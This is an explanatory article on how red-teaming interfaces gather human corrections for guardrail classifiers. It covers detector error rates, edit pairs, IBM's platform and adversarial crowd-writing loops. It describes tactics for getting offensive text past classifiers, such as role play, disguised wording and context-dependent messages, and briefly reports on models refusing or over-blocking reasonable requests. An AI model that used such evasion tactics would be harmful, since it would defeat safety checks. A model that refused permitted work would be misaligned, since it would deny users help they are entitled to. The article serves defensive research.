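# Human red-teaming interfaces for collecting feedback on guardrail classifiers

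## What mistakes do guardrail classifiers make, and why ask people to find them?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by continuing a prompt, the question or instruction that a user types. Because these models can produce abuse, prejudice or dangerous instructions, companies that offer them often add a guardrail classifier, or "detector", a second program that checks the text going in, the text coming out, or both. The detector scores the text for harm, and the operator decides what happens when the score is high. For instance, the system may refuse the request or pass it to a less capable model.

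One way to find a detector's mistakes is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail and recording its failures. The practice comes from the military and computer security. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes how it usually works with systems that generate text or images. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to bring out undesirable behaviour, and then analyse the evidence to reduce the misbehaviour and test later models. Participants bring out the behaviour mostly by typing a prompt, looking at the reply, and adapting their next prompt. If they also mark on the screen what went wrong, the session produces labelled examples that developers can use to correct the detector.

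### How a detector reaches its verdict

A detector turns a text into a number and compares the number with a threshold. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a rule that comes down to this:

flag the text x if σ(f(x) + b) > τ

Here f is a function learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Lowering the threshold τ catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. To learn f, developers collect texts already labeled harmful or harmless and adjust the numbers inside the classifier until its scores fit the labels.

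*Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes an IBM Research library for large language models (LLMs) with a separate detector for each kind of harm. One detects open hate and profanity, and another detects implicit hate. A stigma detector is meant to flag text in which someone turns down a babysitter because of her facial scars, and a "covert safety" detector is meant to flag advice to light a match to find a gas leak. Others detect manipulative prompts or answers that the source documents do not support. The team built most of the detectors from BERT, a language model that reads text but does not write it, or from similar models. One compact version had around 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while LLMs have billions. IBM ran three of the detectors in an internal prompt laboratory with more than 25,000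 users.

Small models of this type are still used where speed matters, but they are no longer typical. *UniGuard* (2026) lists Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 among the widely used detectors, and both are language models further trained to classify prompts and replies. Other detectors check a text against a policy or check the whole record of an AI agent's actions. Some write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which improves accuracy but slows the detector. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) moved that reasoning into the model's internal states and made it about 13 times faster. The test suite for *PGuard* (2026) includes images and one collection in 17 languages.

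The large laboratories also use probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the language model it guards, so it adds almost no computation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system in which a probe screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a stronger stage, which combines a probe with a language-model classifier. The system examines each reply together with its prompt, because a reply in coded language can look innocent by itself. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial.

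### Two kinds of error, and what they cost

A false positive is a harmless text that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it misses. The table sorts 100 invented texts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 | 5 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Harmless | 10 (false positives) | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, is 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall, the share of harmful texts that the detector flags, is 15 of 20, or 75%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here, and it is low if either one is low. A detector that flagged all 100 texts would have perfect recall but a precision of 20% and an F1 of 0.33. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that flagged nothing would still be correct on 80 of the 100 texts.

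The invented detector is not unusually bad. IBM's detector for implicit hate had a precision of 0.62, a recall of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.67 on its main test set. (Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of texts in a collection that are harmful, so the figure does not carry over from one collection to another.)

F1 weights precision and recall equally, but people who run detectors often care more about one than the other. Achintalwar and colleagues argue that a false negative is the worse error for end users, because they then see the harmful text. Kramár and colleagues instead set their threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare and false alarms would affect everyone else. Anthropic accepted many false alarms in biology, where it feared that its model Fable 5 could help someone build a weapon. According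 to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked and diverted to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and that diversions fell by about 85% in the company's own tests.

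*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two ways to set the threshold. The first maximises the sum of recall and the share of harmless texts that pass. The second uses the most permissive threshold that still catches every harmful text in the available data, though it may miss harmful texts outside that data. For a given set of scores, changing the threshold can only trade missed harmful texts for blocked harmless ones, or the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error requires better scores, and to improve the scores a developer has to know which texts the detector gets wrong.

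### Whose mistake is it?

A red-teaming session tests both a language model and a detector. The model can produce something harmful, and the detector can separately misjudge the model's output, so it is easy to blame the wrong system. Suppose a user asks whether to hire a babysitter who has facial scars. The replies in this example are invented.

| The model's reply | The detector | What failed |
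|---|---|---|
| "Scars tell you nothing about how she looks after children." | passes it | nothing |
| "No, keep that freak away from your kids." | flags it | the language model |
| "I'd choose someone the children will find easier to look at." | passes it | the language model and the detector |
| "It is wrong to say that people with scars make bad babysitters." | flags it | the detector |

Only the language model needs correcting for the insult, since the detector caught it. The polite prejudice about looks needs corrections to both the reply and the label. The last reply is a good answer that the detector flagged, so anyone who only counted flags would record it as a failure of the language model. A red-teamer who stops once the model has said something awful will never find that case.

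Each piece of feedback needs a feedback target, which is the language model or detector it will be attributed to. IBM's interface lets people edit a harmful output, which produces an edit pair of the original and its cleaned-up version. People can also add an error tag to mark a detector's label as wrong.

### Text unlike the training data

A classifier learns the patterns that separate harmful from harmless texts in its training set. If insulting claims about a group appear there almost only in hateful posts, the classifier will rely on them as a sign of hate. That sign becomes unreliable in other kinds of text, where harmless posts may also contain such claims.

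IBM's researchers ran into this when they used their detectors on the output of language models. They had trained the detectors largely on text written by people, such as social media posts. To test them, they put provocative questions to several language models, had people or AI judges label the answers, and looked for cases where the detectors disagreed with the labels. The detectors did badly on long answers, which the researchers traced to a training set of mostly short utterances. They also did badly on the intricate, evasive answers that cautious, wordy models such as Meta's Llama 2 tend to give.

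*When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) revised the second of those explanations. It followed up IBM's detector for social bias, which flagged far too much harmless text. Three of the researchers labelled Llama 2's answers by hand, and at first they too blamed evasiveness. They then found that the main cause was the detector's failure to distinguish using a hateful statement from mentioning it, a difference other researchers had described at about the same time. Llama 2 often answered that "it is not accurate to say" some toxic thing, repeating the toxic thing in the process, and the detector flagged these rebuttals as well as the toxic statements themselves.

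On a test set of about 10,400 texts, half of them hate speech and half replies arguing against it, the detector flagged 82% of the harmless replies and missed only 5% of the hate speech. Adding a second model, trained on generated pairs of biased and unbiased statements, cut the false positives to 33% but raised the misses to 8%. Comparing labels had shown that the detector was wrong, but somebody had to read the misjudged answers to learn why.

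Differences in style can also cause errors. When Achintalwar and colleagues tested an early version of the implicit-hate detector on some 5,000 harmless texts written like news headlines, it labelled only 15% of them correctly. Accuracy rose to 95% after they added text of the same kind to the training data, though they warn that the new version may have overfitted to that source. They also found that their detectors were overconfident on unfamiliar text, often giving extreme scores to wrong verdicts, so the scores were little help in choosing which verdicts to check.

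Larger and newer detectors have the same problem. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple probe on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 14% of these requests in short test prompts and 99% of those buried in very long prompts. Better probe designs cut the miss rate on long prompts to below 5%, so a team can close this particular gap once it knows the gap exists.

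*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten public detectors on benchmark prompts and on new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, was 91.0% accurate on the benchmark prompts but 33.8% on the new ones, whereas one of IBM's Granite Guardian models lost only 6.5 points. The study attributes such drops to benchmark prompts that had leaked into training data, though the new prompts may also have been harder. Detectors can also do badly on harms that public datasets rarely contain, such as scams and attempts to lure users off a platform. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), some detectors that do well on general benchmarks had an F1 below 30% on a test set that included these harms.

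Guardrail classifiers also raise false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite are more likely to flag harmless text when it contains more suspicious-looking phrases. Llama Guard 3 and 4 raise few false alarms on harmless prompts but lag on test sets that mix harmful and harmless prompts.

### Why another model cannot settle every dispute

When a detector and a red-teamer disagree, the cheap solution is to ask a stronger language model, which is sensible for bulk work. Kramár and colleagues found that sending a probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty are wide.

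Guardrail classifiers have trouble with cases that remain in dispute. On data labelled by cybersecurity experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of short attacks and flagged 14% of harmless questions that resembled attacks. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged fewer of those harmless questions (7%) but missed more of the attacks (16%). In the comparison by Nagireddy and colleagues on 180 texts, GPT-4 flagged 9% of the harmless ones and missed 20% of the hateful ones. Llama Guard 2 even flagged a passage arguing that children with Down syndrome do well among other children.

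Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than it seems. If both learned from similar text, both may misclassify a rebuttal as an insult, and a third model's label would add little. Achintalwar and colleagues also worry that a large model's own biases will affect its judgments. They had an interest in making this argument because they were recommending their own detectors, but the error rates above support it.

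Human labels give a reference point outside the models. The error rates for Gemini could be calculated only because experts had decided beforehand which requests were attacks, though the researchers suspect some of those labels are wrong. Developers still collect such labels. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) assembled a human-annotated benchmark of 32,460 samples in 15 categories of harm, because existing datasets each covered only some of the risks and categorized them inconsistently. People can also point out that a rule itself is wrong, which is why Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company about its rewritten biology rules. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers learn from synthetic data generated to fit written rules. In a system like that, people label fewer individual texts and spend more time attacking the classifiers, over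 1,700 hours in that project.

Human labels don't settle every dispute either. IBM's researchers give the example "People from other countries do not have the same values as us." Whether this expresses stigma depends on who is speaking, to whom, and about which values, and the annotator sees none of that. The researchers recommend having several people label each text and recording their disagreements.

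## How does an interface record corrections to a model and to its detector?

A red-teamer may have to correct both a language model's reply and a detector's label. Achintalwar and colleagues describe a web platform from IBM Research that lets people make both corrections in one session.

### IBM's platform, step by step

Users start a session by typing their own prompt or picking one of 13 examples from a drop-down list. The examples had produced harmful outputs in earlier experiments, and many draw on research about stigma. In one, a person with type 2 diabetes asks whether a stranger in a café would want to date them, and in another, a well-qualified Muslim applicant asks whether they will get the job. Every example also tells the model to think step by step, so the model writes out its reasoning, which may show prejudice even when the final advice is polite.

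The user then chooses a language model in a sidebar, adjusts its settings and clicks "generate". The user can edit the output, run a detector on it, or both.

To edit an output, the user rewrites it until it is no longer harmful. The interface highlights the differences from the original. The user can view all the changes, only the added words, or only the removed words, which appear on a red background.

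The user runs a detector by picking it in the sidebar and gets back harm labels and scores. Hovering over an underlined sentence shows its score, and sentences the detector classifies as harmful appear in red text. A table shows the average score for the whole output.

That average can hide a harmful sentence. If a detector scored three sentences at 0.02, 0.94 and 0.03, the average would be only 0.33. Sentence scores can mislead too. IBM's social-bias detector often flagged answers that repeated a prejudice in order to reject it, and a detector that scores each sentence alone cannot account for a rejection in the next sentence.

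Finally, the user gives feedback on the language model or on a particular detector, though the screen makes it hard to tell which one the feedback will go to. The platform stores the feedback in a database with its "full lineage information", which identifies what produced the text and the label.

Achintalwar and colleagues report no user study of the platform, though they mention such studies as a future opportunity. They therefore give no figures for how long a correction takes, how often two users agree, or how many detector errors users overlook. They also had not yet used the feedback to improve anything. They planned to use it on the detectors through model editing, which changes a trained model's behaviour on particular cases, and unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples. The detector improvements they measured, such as the one from adding headline-style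 text, did not come from this feedback.

### One correction, from prompt to database

In the following invented example, a user asks for job advice, the model gives a prejudiced answer, and the detector misses it. Achintalwar and colleagues do not publish their database layout, so the fields are a guess at what a full record would need.

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "I have a stammer. Should I apply for a job on a telephone helpline?" |
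| Language model | Model A, version 1.2, with its settings |
| Original output | "Helpline staff talk to callers all day. Callers lose patience with people who stammer, so leave this job to fluent speakers. Many helplines also need staff for email." |
| Edited output | "Helpline staff talk to callers all day. Callers get used to people who stammer, so don't leave this job to fluent speakers. Many helplines also need staff for email." |
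| Detector | Stigma detector, version 3, threshold 0.5 |
| Sentence scores | 0.02, 0.34, 0.03 |
| Detector's label for sentence 2 | Harmless |
| Error tag for sentence 2 | Wrong, should be harmful |
| Feedback targets | Model A for the edit, the stigma detector for the tag |
| Annotator and date | Annotator 17, 3 March |

The tag is hard to interpret without the version numbers and the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.3, the detector will flag the second sentence and the tag will no longer describe a mistake. The annotator's judgement that the sentence is harmful still holds, so the database should store that judgement as well as the word "wrong". The language model's version matters because a later version may never produce this reply, and a developer checking whether the problem has gone needs to know which version produced it.

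A developer can derive four training examples from the record:

- for the detector, the original second sentence with the label "harmful";
- for the detector, the edited second sentence with the label "harmless";
- for the language model, the prompt with the edited reply as an answer to imitate;
- for the language model, the prompt with both replies and a note that the edited one is better.

The examples for the language model go beyond IBM's stated plans, which concern only the detectors. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to use such examples. Developers can train the model to reproduce the edited text or use preference learning, which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. In most preference data, the two replies are separate samples from the model. An edited reply shares most of its wording with the original because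 the user made it by changing the model's text.

An annotator may leave a sentence alone because they approve of it or because they stopped reading, so an unedited sentence is weaker evidence of harmlessness than one that somebody has explicitly marked as harmless. Here, the annotator left the first and third sentences alone, and a developer could count both as harmless. But another annotator might have cut the third, since it steers the user away from the telephone job.

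The edit and the error tag also cover different mistakes. If the detector had flagged the harmless first sentence, the annotator would have had nothing to remove and could have recorded the false positive only with a tag. The tag would have given the developer a corrected label but no edit pair. To make a pair, someone would have to rewrite the harmless sentence as a harmful one, which IBM's workflow does not require.

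### What an edit adds to a yes-or-no label

The original reply has 28 words, and a label of "harmful" on the whole reply doesn't identify what in it is harmful. If other harmful replies in the training set also mention stammering, the classifier may learn to rely on the word "stammer". The edited reply contains the same word but has the opposite label, so the classifier has to use something else to distinguish the two.

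An editor changes a text just enough to reverse its label, and developers add the new version to the training set. Researchers call the edited texts counterfactually augmented data.

The arithmetic is simple for a classifier that adds up weighted word counts. Let x be the word counts of the original text, x′ those of the edited text, and w the weights the classifier has learned. The difference between the two scores is then

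f(x′) − f(x) = w · (x′ − x)

Words that appear equally often in both versions cancel out, so the classifier can separate the two texts only by changing the weights of words that the editor added or removed. Most current detectors are more complicated and also account for word order, but an edit pair still pushes them toward relying on what the editor changed.

Pairs also help developers diagnose a detector's mistakes. Suppose the stigma detector gives the harmful sentence a score of 0.34 and the edited second sentence, which is harmless, a score of 0.36. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful sentence would also flag the harmless one, so moving the threshold cannot fix this mistake.

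An interface can ask annotators to highlight the harmful words instead of editing the text. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) acknowledges that highlights are easier to collect than edits, but says it is less clear how to train neural networks on them. Highlighting also doesn't produce a harmless version of the text.

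Editors do not always locate the problem in the same place. Kaushik and colleagues gave each of 2,500 film reviews to two crowd workers, who had to turn a negative review into a positive one or the reverse. The researchers then divided the number of positions that both workers changed by the number that either changed. This overlap was 25.5% overall, falling from 42% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 16% for the longest ones. There are many ways to reverse a review, so a low overlap doesn't mean that one of the workers was wrong. One person's edit shows only one way to remove the harm, and developers should not assume that it marks every place where the harm is.

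### Do classifiers learn better from edit pairs?

Kaushik and colleagues told the workers to reverse the verdict, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One edit turned "3 stars out of 10" into 8 stars, and another made praise sarcastic by putting it in quotation marks. The researchers inspected every edited review and rejected about 2%.

They then trained several classifiers on 3,400 reviews. They trained one version of each classifier on original reviews only, and the other on equal numbers of original and edited reviews. The table shows the percentage of test reviews that two of these classifiers labeled correctly. The support vector machine (SVM) is a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each word.

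| Training reviews | SVM on originals | SVM on edited reviews | BERT on originals | BERT on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

When trained only on original reviews, the SVM did little better than guessing on the edited ones. Simple classifiers of this kind had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. Editors left such words in place because they don't determine a review's verdict, so the words no longer predicted the verdict in the mixed training set. Each classifier scored less than two points lower on original reviews when trained on the mixed set.

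Training on the mixture also improved accuracy on text from other sources, which is a fairer test than edited reviews like those in the training data. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of classifier and these three sources, the mixture did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

However, these comparisons hold the number of texts equal, and edits cost more than labels. Workers earned 65 cents for editing a review, which took about five minutes, and 15 cents for checking a label in a companion task. BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews reached 93.2% on original reviews, compared with 88.5% when trained on the mixture, but only 88.3% on edited reviews, compared with 95.1%. The researchers did not publish results for that larger training set on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp, so a team with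 a fixed budget might still do better on unfamiliar text by buying plain labels.

Film reviews are also very different from the harmful text that guardrail classifiers detect. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, ran a more relevant experiment on sexism and hate speech. They trained classifiers with and without texts that crowd workers or experts had edited to reverse the label. When edited texts were included, they made up about half of the training data for hate speech, and some edits made hateful texts harmless while others did the reverse. For sexism, a quarter of the training texts were edited, and every edit turned a sexist text into a harmless one.

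The researchers tested the classifiers on texts that were likely to cause false alarms. One test used tweets with words for identity groups or, for sexism, gendered words. Another was HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short cases that covers 29 specific abilities, such as recognising that an apparent slur can have an innocent meaning. The next table shows how BERT's scores changed when the researchers added edited texts to its training set. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts.

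| Test | Macro F1 | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets with identity words | 0.60 → 0.65 | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Sexism, tweets with gendered words | 0.57 → 0.65 | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Sexism, HateCheck cases about women | 0.49 → 0.53 | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |

F1 rose and misses fell in every row, but false alarms rose in three of the four. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common sexist tweets are. About half of the tweets with gendered words were sexist. If only 100 out of 10,000 tweets were sexist and the error rates stayed the same, training on the edited texts would cut misses from 64 to 33 but raise the number of harmless tweets flagged from 1,584 to 3,663. A moderation team that had to read all of those would probably stop using the new classifier.

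Some of this trade-off may be equivalent to moving the threshold. Sen and colleagues report error rates at only one threshold for each classifier, so their results don't show whether a lower threshold on the old classifier would have caught many of the same sexist tweets with a similar number of false positives.

The exception is hate speech on HateCheck, where both kinds of error fell sharply. False alarms still rose on the tweets. The researchers read the HateCheck cases that only the new classifier got right and found friendly statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Most of the hate-speech edits (55%) had changed words that express emotion, which may have trained the classifier to give the feeling more weight than the name of the group. Making edits in both directions may also have helped, though the experiment did not isolate their effect.

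### What a classifier may learn from the edit instead

A plausible cause of the false alarms is that annotators can remove the prejudice from a sentence by changing the group instead of the claim about it. In the invented record, the annotator kept "people who stammer" and changed the claim. A quicker edit would turn "Callers lose patience with people who stammer" into the harmless "Callers lose patience with people who shout". But in the weighted-word classifier above, all the words except "stammer" and "shout" cancel out. To separate the two sentences, the classifier has to treat "stammer" as a sign of harm, and it will then tend to flag what people write about their own stammers.

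Sen and colleagues tested this by sorting the edits into types. Edits that changed identity or gender words tended to produce the highest false positive rates, most clearly on HateCheck. For hate speech, mixing these edits with other types, such as inserting a negation, reduced false positives without lowering F1. An interface could therefore ask editors to keep the group in the sentence when possible. It could also count how often editors remove a group's name, since the platform already computes which words they removed.

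Editors may also change too little. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyzes this problem with a simple model in which an edit turns a text x into x + z. The change z consists of z_r, for features that determine the label, and z_s, for features that only correlate with it. An ideal edit leaves the correlated features alone, so z_s = 0. But when several features determine the label and editors change only some of them, the unchanged ones appear in both harmful and harmless texts, and the classifier learns to ignore them.

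Workers who follow simple patterns make this more likely. If annotators always corrected harmful replies by removing the rude words, and few of the replies contained any other kind of harm, a detector trained on the pairs would become good at spotting rudeness. But it would learn little about polite advice to keep away from some group, the kind of harm IBM's stigma detector was meant to catch.

The opposite fault is an edit that changes more than the harm. Annotators often also shorten the reply, correct a fact or fix the grammar, and the resulting pair doesn't identify which change made the text harmless. If many annotators delete the bad sentence, the harmless replies will tend to be shorter, and the detector may learn to treat short replies as harmless.

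Edited text can have a recognisable style. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This had a limited effect in their data because the edited reviews included both positive and negative ones. In IBM's workflow, people only edit harmful text to make it harmless. If a training set contained only these edit pairs, every harmful text would be the model's own and every harmless one would have been edited by a person. A detector could score well by recognising the human edits, and would then fail on ordinary model output, which no person has edited. Adding unedited harmless replies would weaken this shortcut, and so would asking some annotators to make harmless replies harmful.

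People also edit for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) examined clinicians' edits to medical notes drafted by language models and, based on its findings, cautioned against assuming that every edit is a correct answer to train on. If experts' edits in their own field vary in value, volunteers' edits on a red-teaming platform probably will too. A short field for the reason behind each edit would let developers set aside edits that only improve the style.

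### Who should do the editing?

Careful edits are slow to make, so developers have tried to automate them. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with edits from three language models as training data for detecting sexism and hate speech. They kept the training sets the same size and tested the classifiers on several unfamiliar datasets. Human edits worked best for hate speech, with ChatGPT's close behind. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. Edits from the two weaker models, Polyjuice and Flan-T5, worked poorly.

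The main problem was that machine edits often failed to reverse the label. Given the sentence "I do not like female engineering teachers", Polyjuice replaced "engineering" with "managers" and left the sexism intact. Sen and colleagues had assumed that every edit succeeded, so this sentence would have entered the training set labeled "non-sexist". ChatGPT rewrote the sentence to express no preference between female and male engineering teachers, which removed the sexism and kept most of the original words. The researchers concluded that a person should check the labels of machine edits. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and current models would presumably fail less often, but a developer would still need a way to notice failures.

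Small edits may also matter less than the theory suggests. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to make looser changes to film reviews. Classifiers trained on the results beat those trained on the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues on most unfamiliar datasets, but did worse when tested on human edits. The benefit of machine edits also depends on the task. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained classifiers on edits made by language models and tested them on edits written by people. The machine edits generally helped classifiers sort texts by topic in every language tested. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they made the classifiers worse in English but could help in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

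Another shortcut is to pair existing replies instead of editing them. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) took a public dataset in which many prompts had several replies, kept only the prompts with at least one safe and one unsafe reply, and matched each prompt's unsafe replies to all of its safe ones. A prompt with three unsafe and four safe replies yields 12 pairs. But the two replies in a pair may differ in length, tone and content as well as in harm, so the pairs lack the main advantage of an edit. The harm labels came from IBM's Granite Guardian, so any mistakes this detector makes enter the training data.

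Human editing can still work on a large scale. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), more than 7,000 people in over 80 regions commented on or edited replies from language models. Three to five people commented on each reply, and a separate group then edited it based on the combined comments. Splitting the work produces a written reason for each edit, which IBM's workflow does not require. However, the editor applies other people's judgement and may miss a harm that none of the commenters mentioned.

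This collection concerns general helpfulness, so it cannot show whether people edit harmful text well. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which drew on the same prompts and replies, filtered out potentially unsafe material, including profanity, illegal content and stereotypes. The direct evidence on harm comes from the experiments on sexism and hate speech, which used classifiers far smaller than the language models many companies now use as detectors.

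### Scoring several replies, or labelling each message

NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes a tool that sends the same attack to several versions of the company's Korean language model at once, whereas IBM's platform shows the output of one model at a time. The annotator receives a topic, such as illegal activities, and a type of attack, such as role-playing, and invents a scenario to fit. The annotator then judges how harmless each model's reply is and gives it an overall score from 0 to 7. If no reply earns a perfect score, the annotator writes a new one that is safe, helpful and correct. The conversation then continues from the most harmful reply, for up to seven turns.

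The scores and the new replies have separate uses. NAVER Cloud trains its language model to imitate the new replies, and turns the scores into pairs in which one reply is better than the other. Four replies that scored 2, 5, 5 and 6, for example, would give five such pairs, since the two that scored 5 are tied. The pairs train a reward model, which gives each reply a number r and learns by reducing

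loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

The loss is 0.69 when the reward model scores both replies equally and falls to 0.31 when it scores the better reply one point higher. The loss uses only the order of the human scores, so a reply rated slightly safer than the other counts as much as one rated far safer. The language model is then trained to produce replies that the reward model rates highly.

This design suits a team that wants a better language model. Annotators can write a new reply instead of fixing a bad one, and NAVER Cloud tells them to give objective information or suggest an alternative where possible, which discourages the evasive answers that safety training can produce. The design is less useful for a detector, because a new reply may share hardly any wording with the harmful one, so the two do not form an edit pair. The overall score also combines harmlessness with helpfulness.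 A low score could mean that a reply is useless or that it is dangerous, so a developer who wanted labels for a detector would have to use the separate judgements of harmlessness. Annotators also never see a detector's output, so the tool records no detector errors.

NAVER Cloud tested two versions of HyperCLOVA X on 305 attacks that it had kept out of training. The attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the smaller version and 7.4% of the time against the larger one. The company did not test a version trained without the tool's data, so these figures do not show how much the tool contributed.

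Teams that don't want to build their own tool can adapt *Red-Teaming in Chat*, a template for the paid Enterprise edition of HumanSignal's annotation software, Label Studio. The annotator chats with a language model on the left of the screen and clicks on a message to bring up questions about it on the right. For the annotator's own messages, the questions cover the level of risk, from benign to clear risk, and the tactic, such as role play or disguised wording. For the model's messages, the annotator chooses between "Compliant", "Safe-refusal", "Policy Violation" and "Over refusal". If the model refused or broke the policy, the annotator also answers a question about the quality of the refusal.

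Message editing is off by default in this template. A team can turn it on for all messages or only for those of one side, such as the model. With editing off, a session produces labels but no edit pairs. Labels are also optional by default, so an annotator can finish a conversation without judging any of it.

The template has no field for a detector's score or for an error tag. The "Over refusal" label comes closest, but it records that the language model refused a reasonable request, not that a detector flagged a harmless text. A team could add a question about the detector, since the layout is an editable text file, but it would also have to display the detector's verdicts.

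| | IBM's platform | HyperCLOVA X tool | Label Studio template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the replies | One model that the user selects | Several HyperCLOVA X models at once | One model that the team selects |
| Correction to the text | User edits the reply | Annotator writes a new reply if none is perfect | Editing off unless the team allows it |
| Judgement recorded | Tag on a detector's wrong label | Harmlessness and an overall score from 0 to 7 | Risk, tactic, outcome and quality of refusal |
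| Detector's verdict on screen | Yes | No | No |

By default, Label Studio also does not let annotators select imported chat messages, so they cannot edit or label them. The exception is messages imported as "predictions", the software's term for answers that a model has supplied in advance. A team with a log of its detector's past mistakes would have to import it as predictions before correcting it in Label Studio.

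## How does red teaming produce labelled data for a classifier?

A correction in a database like IBM's starts with someone finding a text that a classifier or a language model got wrong. Red-teamers can attack the classifier by writing texts until it misjudges one. They can also provoke the language model into harmful replies, which they or other people then label.

| | Attacking the classifier | Attacking the language model |
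|---|---|---|
| Author of the labelled text | A person | The language model |
| Success | The classifier gives the wrong label | The model produces something harmful |
| Source of the label | The writer's intention, usually checked by other people | A judgement that someone makes after reading the reply |
| Likely gap in the data | Text in the style of a language model | Cases that the classifier gets wrong |

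A detector that checks outputs mostly sees machine-written text, and IBM's detectors, trained on people's posts, did badly on such text, which is a reason to attack the language model. But the detector may already catch many of the harmful replies this produces, and those add little to its training. IBM's platform combines the two approaches by having the user provoke a reply, run a detector on it and tag any mistake. Red-teamers' prompts can also be used to train detectors that check what users write.

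### Build it, break it, fix it

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) at Facebook tested a basic loop for attacking and retraining a classifier, which they adapted from a method for writing secure programs. They first trained BERT as a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about a tenth of which were offensive. Crowd workers then tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would miss. The researchers retrained it on the messages that got through and repeated the process.

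Workers had to write a message that they considered offensive and the classifier marked as safe. A message counted as offensive if it wasn't "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Half the time the screen also gave them a topic, such as Gouda cheese or bowling, to vary the messages. Workers could win up to five points, which had no cash value. They had two tries at each point and saw the classifier's verdict after each message, so they could learn from a failed first try.

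Each of three rounds collected 1,000 successful messages. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest retrained one.

| Round | Average score out of 5 | Share of messages that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 31% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 18% |

Falling scores alone don't prove that the classifier improved, because workers in the later rounds had two classifiers to beat. But both classifiers scored the same messages, so they can be compared directly. In round 3, the original flagged 17% of the workers' messages and the newest flagged 81%.

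The researchers then showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. The average score rose again, to 2.89, because workers could now write messages that were offensive only in context. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" The researchers trained classifiers on 3,000 of these replies. The best one reached an F1 of 0.66 with the preceding conversation as input and 0.59 without it. An interface should therefore store the conversation along with the message.

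Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, to find out whether having one helps. In samples of 100 messages of each type, 13 of the freely written messages contained profanity, compared with none of the adversarial ones. More of the adversarial messages contained negation (23 against 12) and figurative language (19 against 11). The table compares the original classifier with two retrained ones by their F1 for offensive messages.

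| Test set | Original | Retrained on freely written messages | Retrained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Freely written messages | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial messages | 0 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

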